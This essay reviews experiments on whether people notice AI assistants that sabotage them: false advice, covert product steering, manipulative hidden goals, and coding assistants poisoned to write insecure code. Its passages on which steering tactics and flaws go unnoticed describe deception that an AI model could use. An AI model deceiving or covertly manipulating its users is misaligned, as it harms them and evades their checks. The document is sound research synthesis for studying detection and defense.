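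The paper is inconsistent about whether the models saw the correct answers. According to one passage, the researchers withheld them, but the description of the data and the prompt both include them. If the models saw the answers, they had the same feedback as the students and could have done well just by counting errors. Otherwise, they would have had to identify the attack from clues in the students' reactions, which would be more impressive. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

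### What people catch by themselves

Without feedback, people can still rely on what they already know. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the adviser won 84% of first conversations when it argued for a true answer and 57% when it argued for a false one. The adviser had no track record yet, so people must have been responding to the claims themselves.

Over all four experiments, participants switched to the model's answer in 82% of first conversations when it argued for the truth and 60% when it argued for a falsehood. If refusing to switch counts as flagging the advice, this is a d′ of about 0.66, considerably better than the 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for people judging lies. But participants felt about 90% sure on these questions. On the last questions, where their confidence averaged 47%, they switched 81% of the time when the model argued for the truth and 78%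 when it argued for a falsehood, a d′ of only 0.11.

People also seem to need a conversation to use what they know. In the third experiment, true one-line hints had no advantage over false ones, perhaps because there was no argument to question. The models gave up in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. They gave up 54% of the time on a puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, where they had to claim that the jar was half full on day 5 instead of day 9. Users may not be able to count on models giving up for long, because GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the sourdough puzzle by then, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes given up on the remaining questions too.

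Participants' confidence was an unreliable guide to whether their answers were right. They were at least 90% sure of only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the adviser. People resisted it better when they knew the answer to the particular question and, to a smaller extent, when they enjoyed effortful thinking.

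People can judge practical advice more easily than trivia because they can imagine what might happen if they follow it. In the laptop study by Lit and colleagues, eight of the 15 participants followed all of the sabotaged chatbot's advice, four followed some of it, and three followed none. The paper also reports that people followed bad advice in 16 of 30 tasks, which doesn't quite fit, since the eight who followed all of it would account for all 16, leaving none for the four who followed some. Participants probably followed the advice partly because the instructions told them to complete each task based on it. One participant reported trusting the chatbot "because I was told to use it".

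How much people distrusted the chatbot varied by topic:

| Topic | Harmful advice | Chatbot's reason | Ratings showing distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen lock | Disable it or choose the longest delay | More convenient | 5 of 6 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | Slow, difficult and unnecessary | 4 of 5 |
| Passwords | Use 3 or 4 characters, or a familiar name | Long passwords are outdated | 3 of 5 |
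| Firewall | Open ports 20 and 21 | Needed to receive anything | 3 of 6 |
| Antivirus | Run two or more programs at once | One may catch what another misses | 2 of 6 |

People doubted the advice about screen locks and encryption because the danger is easy to picture. A passer-by can use an unlocked laptop, and a thief can read unencrypted files, which people understood without knowing how encryption works. The task description also helped by mentioning that the laptop might hold customers' names and addresses, and convenience seemed a poor reason to take that risk.

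The antivirus advice was also bad, since people should run only one antivirus program at a time. But the chatbot's reason sounds like common sense, because a second line of defense is usually a good idea. One participant called it "a smart move". People had to know something specific about antivirus software to see the problem, and the two who distrusted the chatbot on this topic both had that knowledge.

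The researchers had expected people to spot the false advice about passwords easily, but opinion was split. They suggest that people are so used to websites having different password rules that one more odd rule didn't stand out.

With about six ratings per topic, these differences could easily be due to chance. A standard test comparing screen locks with antivirus software gives a p-value of about 0.24. The participants' comments are better evidence than the counts, and they mostly support this explanation.

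People also judged the chatbot by its directions for finding settings in Windows, which had little to do with the quality of its advice. They could see immediately whether a menu was where the directions said. One participant's trust rose from two to three out of five during the screen lock task, apparently because the directions worked, even though the chatbot was using them to explain how to turn the lock off. Another participant lost all trust in the chatbot after trying to follow its firewall directions in the wrong program. An assistant can therefore use accurate directions, which are easy to check, to gain trust in bad advice that is harder to check.

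Vague doubts did little to protect people. Several participants in the laptop study followed advice they doubted, including the one who doubted the firewall advice. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports a larger gap between doubt and action. Researchers planted faults in a language model's responses and let people request changes. Participants agreed with the faulty paragraph 24% of the time when they noticed the specific fault, 90% when they merely suspected that something was wrong, and 92% when they noticed nothing.

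In that study, participants reported noticing the specific fault in 50% of faulty responses and named it in their request for changes in 38%. When the model had first asked clarifying questions, the figures were 40% and 30%, although the difference in noticing was not statistically significant. Within that group, people named 23% of the faults adjacent to a clarifying question and 37% of the others. Perhaps they assumed that the model would get something right if it had asked about it.

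There is little sign that catching one falsehood makes people warier of the next. In both of Jones and colleagues' experiments without feedback, people often resisted the always-wrong adviser's claims in the early conversations, but on the last question they trusted it as much as other people trusted the always-right one. The researchers suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

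*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) offers a hint that people become warier. After an AI recommendation contradicted a strong belief and barely changed it, participants changed their beliefs on the next task 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. But people who rarely change their minds also produce more of these cases, and the evidence was mixed once the researchers controlled for such differences between people.

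### Error or malice

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who had talked to the always-wrong adviser knew that it was unreliable but had no clear view of whether it was mistaken or working against them. At the end, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser had made errors or had incorrect information, and how likely it was that someone had intentionally instructed it to argue for an incorrect answer. Those who had talked to the always-wrong adviser gave average ratings of 5.7 out of 7 for error and 5.9 for instruction. When asked whether they would follow its advice in real life, they gave it only 2.5 out of 7.

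Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice. They may be right, but the ratings are weaker evidence than they look. People rated the two explanations on separate scales, so they could sensibly call both likely. The second question also suggested the idea of deliberate deception, and even the adviser with a perfect record got 4.2 on it. Most importantly, the experiment had no comparison adviser that made honest mistakes.

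Participants also had little evidence to judge the adviser by. An adviser that guessed would get all four two-option questions wrong one time in 16, and many people get these questions wrong. As the earlier calculation on attribution showed, a handful of errors should leave a careful person unsure whether they were deliberate.

The experiments without feedback give mixed results on whether people sense deception. In the second, people's ratings of deliberate deception did not differ significantly with the adviser's record. In the third, students who had talked to the always-wrong adviser rated it as more deceptive than others rated the always-right one, even though their estimates of how often it was wrong did not reflect its record. Students who had received only hints showed no such difference, so something in the conversations may have seemed dishonest. When the models argued for false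 answers, they used less mathematics and more often acknowledged the participant's point before contradicting it, but nobody tested whether participants noticed this. If participants did sense something, it did not protect them, since the always-wrong adviser's answer prevailed on the last question 48% of the time.

When nobody asks about sabotage, people seem to think first of malfunction. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) showed 28 people a conversation in which an AI suggested increasingly fantastical vacation plans. Fifteen called this bad behavior. They usually complained that the AI had said untrue things by mistake, and far fewer described it as deception. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), 59 people read replies that did not fit the conversation. Those who thought an AI had written the replies attributed them to misunderstanding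 455 times, compared with 177 times for those who thought a person had. Neither study involved sabotage or harm to participants, so they show only which explanation comes to mind first.

The laptop study is closer to the real situation. None of its participants reported suspecting deception before the researchers revealed it. Those who noticed bad advice found innocent explanations. One thought the chatbot was trying to maximize the time before the screen locked and had forgotten about security.

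People expect a mistake to be limited to one subject, whereas sabotage would be a reason to doubt everything the assistant says. Two participants recognized that the screen lock advice was wrong and rated their trust in the chatbot at one and two out of five. They next used the same sabotaged chatbot to choose a password. Both raised their trust to three, and one of them made a password out of a person's name and a pet's name.

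## Experiments with assistants that serve a hidden goal

An assistant can work against its user without saying anything false, by choosing which true things to mention. A shopping assistant might, for example, praise one book at length and describe the others flatly. As with sandbagging, a user who checks its statements will find nothing wrong unless they can compare them with an honest assistant's answer. Feedback helps less than with false advice, because nobody later learns which book was the right one to buy.

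The main remaining clue is that the answer is one-sided. Several experiments have tested how much such answers change people's choices and how many people notice.

### Steering people toward a product

In the largest of these tests, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book to receive from a catalog of about 5,500 titles. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that put the sponsored books at the top. The others chatted with an assistant that ran on one of five models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, and recommended five books at a time.

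For some of the people who chatted, the assistant put the sponsored book first but showed the catalog's own descriptions. For others, the system prompt instructed the assistant to promote the sponsored book, either forcefully or subtly enough to avoid suspicion. The last group got forceful promotion with "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the assistant would promote some products.

Afterward, the researchers asked the chat groups, "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?" People who said yes then picked out the books they thought the assistant had favored.

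| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Share of the books they picked out that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Chat, subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |
| Chat, forceful persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chat, forceful persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |

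Compared with the chat that only changed the order of the books, forceful persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points and the share noticing bias by 12. Subtle persuasion raised them by 14 and 4 points, though the 4-point increase could be due to chance. With either approach, roughly three more people chose a sponsored book for each additional person who noticed bias.

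None of these groups used an honest assistant, since even the first two versions secretly favored sponsored books. But when search-page users reported bias, the books they picked out were sponsored only slightly more often than the 20% expected from guessing. Most of these users were probably reacting to something else, so about 11% is a reasonable stand-in for a false-alarm rate. Using the 10.7% from the chat that only reordered books gives a d′ of about 0.48 for forceful persuasion and 0.19 for subtle persuasion. The second is slightly below the 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for people judging lies.

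The main difficulty was noticing the persuasion, since people who noticed it could usually identify what the assistant was promoting. Length and tone were both clues in the forceful version, where descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than the others and almost always more gushing. The subtle assistant had instructions to keep descriptions similar in length, which cut the gap to 29 words.

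However, the best predictors of whether someone would choose the sponsored book were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them, not gushing praise. These tactics are probably harder to notice, because a reader who doesn't know a book can't tell that its description is too flat. The models chose their own tactics, so this is a correlation, and some conversations may have made both the tactics and the choice more likely.

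The assistants often made plausible claims about a sponsored book's reputation that the catalog didn't support, although they rarely contradicted the catalog outright. Participants had little chance to check these claims because the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online.

Everyone in the group that saw the labels had been warned that the chatbot would promote some products, but 60% said they noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to what the chatbot wrote about the books. Some may also have thought that open promotion doesn't count as bias. The labels did not significantly reduce how often people chose sponsored books.

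Participants in an earlier experiment noticed the steering much more often. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had 528 people in the United Kingdom chat with a GPT-4 assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels and say which they would buy. The researchers told the model to subtly favor one novel while staying truthful.

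For example, one participant liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant acknowledged that *Kafka on the Shore*, in which cats talk, was the closer match, but suggested that the realistic *Norwegian Wood* might make "a refreshing contrast". By the end, the participant was leaning toward *Norwegian Wood* and thanked the assistant. Fact-checking the conversation would not have revealed that the assistant was steering the participant.

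Werner and colleagues estimate that 36% of people would have switched books if the assistant had favored the other one. They also asked whether people felt the assistant "was trying to influence your choice towards a particular book". Contrary to what the paper's title suggests, 61% said yes, and 96% of those people correctly named the book it favored.

Several features of the experiment made the steering easier to notice. The instructions explained that the assistant acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and people could earn a bonus for correctly answering the questions about steering. There were only two books, and the assistant mentioned the one it was steering people toward about 15 times per conversation and the other about nine times.

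The experiment had no neutral assistant, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate. But people who guessed yes would have named the wrong book about half the time, and only 4% did, so probably no more than about 8% of the yes answers were guesses. Even people who noticed the steering chose the favored book more often than they would have by chance.

### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

People may not expect a chatbot that is helping them plan meals to try to sell them things. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, had 179 people use a chatbot for everyday tasks such as writing stories and cover letters. Some used a normal chatbot, some used one that worked product mentions into its answers, and some used one that did this and also displayed a "Sponsored" button. The researchers had told everyone that the study was about the chatbot's personality.

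The researchers first asked participants about products and brands, and only later asked them to rate whether the chatbot was advertising to them or trying to manipulate them. In the groups that saw ads, between 67% and 88% noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant "felt like it was just giving suggestions". About half of the people who had the "Sponsored" button did not notice it.

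When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, people rated its answers as more credible and helpful with unlabeled ads than with no ads, apparently because some took the brand names for references or sources. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. After learning about the ads, people called them manipulative and intrusive.

Ads were easier to spot when they had nothing to do with the task. One participant thought product links could be useful in advice about cleaning a bathroom but did not want them in a cover letter. Another recognized the ads immediately because "most LLMs do not do that". The unfamiliarity of ads in chatbots will probably become a less useful clue, since companies have started testing them in real products. Tang and colleagues did not measure purchases, but 27 people asked the chatbot follow-up questions about products it had advertised.

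### Hidden goals that harm the user

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that steered people toward choices designed to be bad for them. The 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each case had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget, and one with hidden subscription costs. Participants rated the options before and after talking with GPT-4o.

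Participants used one of three assistants. The first was neutral. The second had a hidden goal and earned points for moving the user toward a particular harmful option. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

The researchers never asked whether people suspected a hidden motive. Instead, they counted how many mentioned signs of one in their feedback.

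| Assistant | Purchases: switched to a harmful option | Purchases: mentioned influence | Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | Emotional problems: mentioned influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 0% | 12.8% | 2.5% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 13.2% | 42.3% | 8.1% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 28.9% | 41.5% | 9.7% |

The paper has two conflicting pairs of figures for purchases, though the effect is large in both. The pair in the abstract is 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden goal.

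The tactics did not make people more likely to switch to a harmful option, but they may have made the assistant's influence easier to notice. In the purchase conversations, more than twice as many people mentioned influence when the assistant had the list of tactics. Each group had fewer than 40 people, though, so the difference was only about six people and could be chance. The version without the list was not especially mild either, since it was instructed to reason about the user's personality and emotions.

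In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the forceful assistant had much more influence than the subtle one. A saboteur therefore can't predict whether making an assistant more forceful will increase its influence.

The figures for noticing are probably too low, because nobody asked participants about hidden motives and some may have had doubts they didn't write down. But hardly anyone accused the neutral assistant of hidden motives, so the suspicions people did mention were probably responses to the manipulation. Most people still found the manipulative assistants helpful, including 87% of those who discussed purchases with the version that had no list of tactics.

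People rarely mentioned influence when they discussed emotional problems, and the differences between the three assistants were not statistically significant for these problems. One reason may be that advice about them is harder to check. A shopper can compare a price with a budget, but someone told to blame themselves for a quarrel has no similar test.

Slanted opinions are even harder to detect, because a reasonable person could hold either view. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts, as judged by 500 independent raters, and the opinions they reported in a later survey. The assistant's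 slant ends up in the user's own text, which may make it harder to recognize as someone else's.

### Pointing out the manipulation as it happens

If people miss these signs, an interface could point them out. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested such an interface with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot secretly tried to move them toward a harmful belief. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions.

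About half of the participants used DISARM, the researchers' interface. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned them that it could be manipulative. A tag under each manipulative reply then named the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). People could click to see the relevant phrase, the tactic, and the hidden goal it might serve.

People moved an average of 15.3 points toward the harmful belief on a 100-point scale without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it. People who had DISARM also thought the advice was more biased (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.3) and trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5, compared with 5.0).

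People became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs during the conversation, with or without the flags. The flags reduced trust in the chatbot's intentions more than they reduced people's intention to act on its advice. As in the laptop study, some people apparently distrusted the adviser but still planned to follow some of its advice.

Most people who used DISARM did not confront the chatbot. They showed no resistance in 40.5% of replies, argued with the content of the advice in 28.4%, and tried to redirect the chatbot in 24.0%, for instance by asking about other options. They challenged its motives in only 4.6%, as in "I need objective advice, not flattery". But the researchers analyzed replies only from people who used DISARM, so they could not measure how the flags changed what people wrote. They also included the first few replies in each conversation, which people wrote before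 the warning appeared.

People who more often went along with the chatbot moved further toward the harmful belief. People who are hard to persuade may also be more likely to argue, so this doesn't show that arguing back protected anyone.

The large effect on beliefs has two possible explanations besides better detection. People who have just learned that a chatbot is manipulating them may not want to report that it changed their minds. They may also have become suspicious of everything it wrote. No group saw DISARM's warnings alongside an honest chatbot, so, as with the misinformation game, the results can't separate better detection from general distrust.

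DISARM also had information that ordinary users would not have. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan that named the tactic it would use, and the flags came from this plan. The researchers had tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately when they labeled the same 100 replies. Their agreement scores were between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model scored at most 0.11 against their labels. Ordinary users would probably struggle to identify the tactics too, since even researchers who knew the list often disagreed about which ones a reply contained.

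Users may still feel that something is wrong. In a trial of an early version, one volunteer felt "that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The chatbot in that trial often manipulated volunteers so blatantly that they noticed without help, and Smith and colleagues made it subtler for the main experiment.

### Is a slanted assistant sabotaged?

Critics could object that most of this is ordinary selling rather than sabotage, much as shops give the best shelves to the products they most want to sell. The book experiment partly supports this objection. Participants could exchange their chosen book for $1, and those the assistant had persuaded were at least as likely to keep it as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points, probably because the sponsored book was always one of five that the software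 had picked to match their request.

But advertising usually comes with protections that a slanted assistant lacks. Sabour and colleagues point out that people are skeptical of advertisers because they know advertisers want to sell them something, and that the law often requires advertisers to disclose sponsorship. Users tend to assume that an assistant is on their side. Smith and colleagues similarly distinguish persuasion, which can offer reasons that people consciously evaluate, from manipulation, which often hides its aim or exploits weaknesses in people's judgment.

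*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a survey of 48 people in which 64.6% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. Some worried that they would miss hidden ads because they trusted the AI. The sample is too small to show what the public thinks, but the responses suggest that people don't consent to hidden advertising just by using a chatbot.

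A slant counts as covert sabotage only if it is deliberate, hidden and harmful to the user. The assistants that pushed people toward harmful purchases and beliefs meet all three conditions. The Murakami assistant does not, because participants knew it worked for a seller. The book assistant with "Sponsored" labels does not either. Without labels, the book assistant is borderline, because its goal was hidden but the harm was slight. It would clearly qualify if it steered people toward worse or overpriced books. A writing assistant with a political slant qualifies only if someone planted the slant to mislead its users.

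## Experiments with poisoned coding assistants

Users can run code, which should make it easier to check than a book recommendation. But running it mainly shows whether it does its job, and a saboteur can make code insecure without breaking it.

### Why working code can be insecure

Suppose an assistant writes a program that encrypts customers' social security numbers. AES, the standard method, scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes, and the programmer has to choose a mode, the rule for applying AES to successive blocks. In the simplest mode, ECB, the program encrypts each block separately with the same key, so the same number always produces the same scrambled text. A thief who copies the database can see which records match. If the thief can also get the program to encrypt numbers of their choice, they can compare the results with the stolen records. Better modes, such as GCM, mix in a fresh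 value for each encryption, so the same number comes out differently each time.

The obvious test is to encrypt a number, decrypt the result and check that it matches the original. ECB always passes, even if a programmer runs the test on every number in the database, so s, the chance that a check reveals the flaw, is zero. Encrypting the same number twice and checking that the results differ would reveal the flaw, but only someone who already knew about the problem would think to write that test.

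Database code can hide flaws in a similar way. A program that looks up students by subject may return the right list for "biology" but be open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types text that the database treats as a command. Testers usually type what honest users would type, so code from a sabotaged assistant would pass their tests, as would code from an honest one. The user can therefore learn almost nothing from a passed test about which assistant wrote the code.

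### Thirty developers with a poisoned assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) reports an early controlled experiment on this kind of sabotage. The study began by surveying 238 people, of whom most were computer science students and 95% had used an AI coding tool. When asked to find the flaws in two short pieces of insecure code, 98 people found the mistake in how one handled a key, 44 found the mistake in the other's AES encryption, and only 20 found both. When explaining why they trusted or distrusted AI-written code, people mostly discussed whether it worked, and only three mentioned security. Of those who replied to a follow-up email, 92% had not heard of poisoning.

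For the experiment, the researchers recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, including 12 who worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten developers used a code generator, which writes a whole snippet from a description in English. Ten used a completion tool, which suggests how to continue a line as the developer types it. The other ten had no AI tool.

Both tools ran on a small open model that the researchers had poisoned with insecure examples. The triggers were ordinary technical terms, such as "sql query", so developers could set off the backdoor just by describing their task. The researchers did not mention the poisoning. They asked everyone to write code to store social security numbers securely, fetch student records from a database, and find the internet address for a domain name (a DNS query).

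The table shows how many developers in each group submitted code with each flaw. The figures in brackets are the shares who got the flaw from the poisoned tool.

| Flaw | Code generator | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the code | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| ECB mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database query open to SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
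| DNS query that lets an attacker run commands | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

One developer without a tool could not finish the encryption task, so the first two figures in the last column are out of nine people. Across all rows, developers using the generator had a flaw in 34 of 40 possible places (85%), compared with 24 of 40 (60%) for those using the completion tool and 16 of 38 (42%) for those using no tool.

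The developers without a tool did better mostly because they copied from better sources, not because they were noticeably more vigilant. Nearly all of them searched the web for how to encrypt data in Python, and four found the same page, whose example used a random key and a secure mode. On the DNS task, eight wrote safe code because they left a setting at its default. Only one wrote a safe database query. The paper is inconsistent about which developer this was, but the one it quotes had made the query safe by accident while fixing errors. A poisoned assistant can therefore do much of its damage because developers use it instead of a web page that would have been safe.

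Web pages also protected people who used the completion tool. Most of them searched the web first, and the tool made no suggestions when they pasted in a complete snippet. The tool had more influence when they ran into errors. One security specialist had chosen a secure mode but accepted the tool's suggestion of the insecure ECB mode while trying to fix an unrelated error. After another error, the specialist also accepted the tool's fixed key, trusting it to supply "a key of the perfect length".

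### What the developers checked

People using the generator typically wrote a short request, skimmed the code for its logic, ran it, and submitted it if the output looked right. Four of the ten were not confident that they understood the code. All ten rated the DNS task "very easy", including the seven whose solutions would have let an attacker run commands.

Only three of the ten developers rejected or repaired any of the flaws. One avoided the tool on the DNS task for fear that its suggestion would keep them from considering other solutions. The same developer replaced ECB with a secure mode but left the fixed key in place.

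Another developer tried to make all three programs secure. They rewrote the database query safely, but ran short of time while trying to generate a random key and used the tool's fixed key instead. For the DNS task, they filtered out special characters. Oh and colleagues count this as secure, but the filter printed in the paper blocks only two characters, and an attacker could use others.

The third declined most of the tool's code because it might not work, but would have happily used it if it were known to be reliable. That kind of doubt protects people less as assistants get better at writing working code.

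Oh and colleagues asked all participants afterward whether they had noticed that the suggested code was vulnerable, but do not report how many had. Without that count, the results show what participants did but not whether they noticed the flaws. Someone who copied code from a web page could avoid a flaw without seeing it, and someone who recognized a flaw might leave it in to finish on time. In the remarks the paper quotes, no participant accuses the tool of deliberate sabotage.

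Security expertise did not clearly help. Among people using the generator, the four security specialists had flaws in 75% of possible places, compared with 92% for the other six. Among those using the completion tool, the specialists did worse, with flaws in 81% of possible places compared with 46% for the others. These groups are so small that either difference could be chance. Most of the specialists knew about the problems in general, but many were unfamiliar with good cryptographic practice, and they said they had concentrated on making the code work. One said, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding". Years of programming experience made no significant difference either.

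The developers earned $12 for tasks that had nothing to do with their jobs, so they may be more careful at work. But the flaws were well known and appeared often in the poisoned model's suggestions, which should have made them easier to catch.

The experiment's biggest weakness is that no participant used an unpoisoned AI assistant, so the results can't show how much of the harm came from the poisoning and how much came from relying on an AI tool at all.

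### Honest assistants also write insecure code

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) provides part of the missing comparison by testing an assistant that nobody had sabotaged. In the study, 47 people, mostly students, worked on five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant that ran on OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model, and 14 worked without one.

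The people with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. For example, 21% of them wrote fully secure encryption code, compared with 43% of those without it, and 36% wrote a secure database query, compared with 50%. The results were mixed on the fifth task, which used the programming language C. When the researchers controlled for experience and security training, the overall effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people who wrote C code with an assistant introduced only 10% more security bugs than people without one.

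Perry and colleagues also saw people rely on functional tests. One participant asked for code to sign messages and received code that worked but was insecure. The participant added a missing library, wrote some tests that passed, and submitted the code. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant most also tended to have the least secure answers, so users' confidence is a poor sign that their code is secure.

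Sabotaged assistants are hard to identify because honest ones also write flawed code. Oh and colleagues report that researchers who tested GitHub's Copilot on risky programming tasks found about 40% of its programs vulnerable. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports a figure of 27% from a 2023 replication. Suppose a poisoned assistant always suggests a flaw in such tasks and an honest one does so 27% of the time. Finding a flaw then makes sabotage only 3.7 times as likely. If one assistant in 10,000 is sabotaged, one flaw raises the probability of sabotage from 0.01% to about 0.04%, and flaws in three independent tasks raise it to about 0.5%. Even a developer who spotted every flaw in the poisoning experiment would have had good reason to blame ordinary error.

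This should change as honest assistants improve. If they made a particular mistake only 1% of the time, seeing it once would raise the probability of sabotage to about 1%, which is still low but about 27 times higher than in the previous example. But this only helps users who can see the mistake.

### How often reviewers find flaws in human-written code

Being busy writing code may not fully explain why developers miss flaws, because reviewers miss them too. Software teams commonly use code review, in which one developer checks another's changes before the team adopts them. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) tested reviewers on web applications that contained SQL injection flaws. The reviewers were not very effective, even though security was the purpose of the review.

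Two later experiments measured how much a hint helps. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software professionals, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. Some versions were open to SQL injection, and others accepted negative numbers, which let users benefit in ways they shouldn't. After the review, the researchers told participants that the code had a vulnerability and let them look again.

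In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review 160 lines of code for registering users. Its two flaws were the use of MD5, an outdated way of scrambling passwords, and an error log that could record an unencrypted password. The researchers told some reviewers to look for security problems and gave others no special instructions.

| Flaw | Found without a hint | Found with a hint |
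|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% | 81% |
| Negative numbers accepted | 21% | 32% |
| MD5 used for passwords | 21% | 61% |
| Password written to a log | 3% | 46% |

For the flaws in the vacation code, the last column includes people who had already found the flaw without a hint. For the registration code, the two columns describe different groups of people.

Reviewers often failed to find the flaws because they weren't looking for them. Some said they had concentrated on the structure or readability of the code, and one reviewer who missed MD5 assumed that "there would be some separate security assessment". Reviewers also needed to know what to look for. Most people recognized SQL injection, which appears in textbooks. The failure to reject negative numbers has no familiar pattern, and two-thirds of reviewers missed it even after learning that the code had a vulnerability. Eight mistook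 an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability. Giving reviewers a checklist did not work significantly better than simply telling them to look for security problems.

In the registration experiment, the researchers told all the reviewers to assume that the code compiled and passed all its tests. The reviewers were in much the same position as a developer who receives working code from a sabotaged assistant, except that the reviewers knew their job was to find problems.

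### How much of the failure is due to sabotage

People seem to overlook insecure code at a high rate whoever wrote it, so most of the difficulty is probably not specific to sabotage. Poisoning changes how often they receive such code, which explains why its effect varied so much between tasks. Nearly all of the developers without a tool left their database query open to SQL injection, so the poisoned generator could hardly make things worse. But only 11% of them chose the ECB encryption mode, because web pages recommended something better, and the generator raised that share to 80%.

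The wording of the task may explain why so many participants wrote unsafe queries. Perry and colleagues told participants that the tasks were about security, and half of those without an assistant wrote a secure query. Oh and colleagues asked for security only when describing how to store social security numbers, and one in ten did. The two experiments also used different programming languages and kinds of participants, but the gap fits the finding that reviewers do much better when told to think about security.

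Many honest mistakes are obvious, but a saboteur can avoid the flaws that most reviewers recognize and choose ones like the unsafe log, which only one of the 33 reviewers without instructions found.

In a newer experiment, described in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) asked 76 freelance developers to write code for storing passwords. Most conditions included an assistant resembling ChatGPT that the researchers had manipulated to suggest using MD5, one of the flaws that reviewers had missed. Security instructions, warnings about insecure suggestions, and official guidelines all made people more aware of security. But 32% of those warned about insecure suggestions still accepted a weak one, mistakenly believing it was secure.

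This figure is close to the 39% of reviewers who missed MD5 after being told to look for security problems. The comparison is loose, because writing code is different from reviewing it, but the explanation may be the same. A warning can make people look harder, but they won't reject MD5 unless they know it is weak.

### From suggestions to agents

Coding assistants are now much more capable than those in the early experiments, but people still tend to overlook security when they use them. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports that 44 professional developers completed security tasks both with and without Copilot. The assistant helped them write code that worked, but nobody wrote a fully secure program with or without it. The researchers had said they would evaluate security, but only a few developers considered it when using Copilot, and many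 did not realize their finished code was insecure.

Asking for security can make a large difference, at least with an assistant that has not been sabotaged. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) studied how 21 students and 80 freelancers stored passwords. Among the freelancers, those told to store passwords securely wrote significantly safer code, and those also told to use AI did better than people who used no AI. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 engineers and similarly found that assistants produce plausible but incomplete security unless the user directs them to do more.

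These results are good news about assistants that haven't been sabotaged, but they could also lead people to rely on a sabotaged assistant for security. Asking a sabotaged assistant for secure code might still help if the sabotage is narrow. In the poisoning experiment, the developer who tried to make all three programs secure got safer code from the poisoned generator by repeatedly asking for it. But a more thorough saboteur could prepare for such requests.

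People in the freelancers' experiment, like those who used the laptop chatbot, were skeptical of the AI's security advice but often followed it anyway by copying its code.

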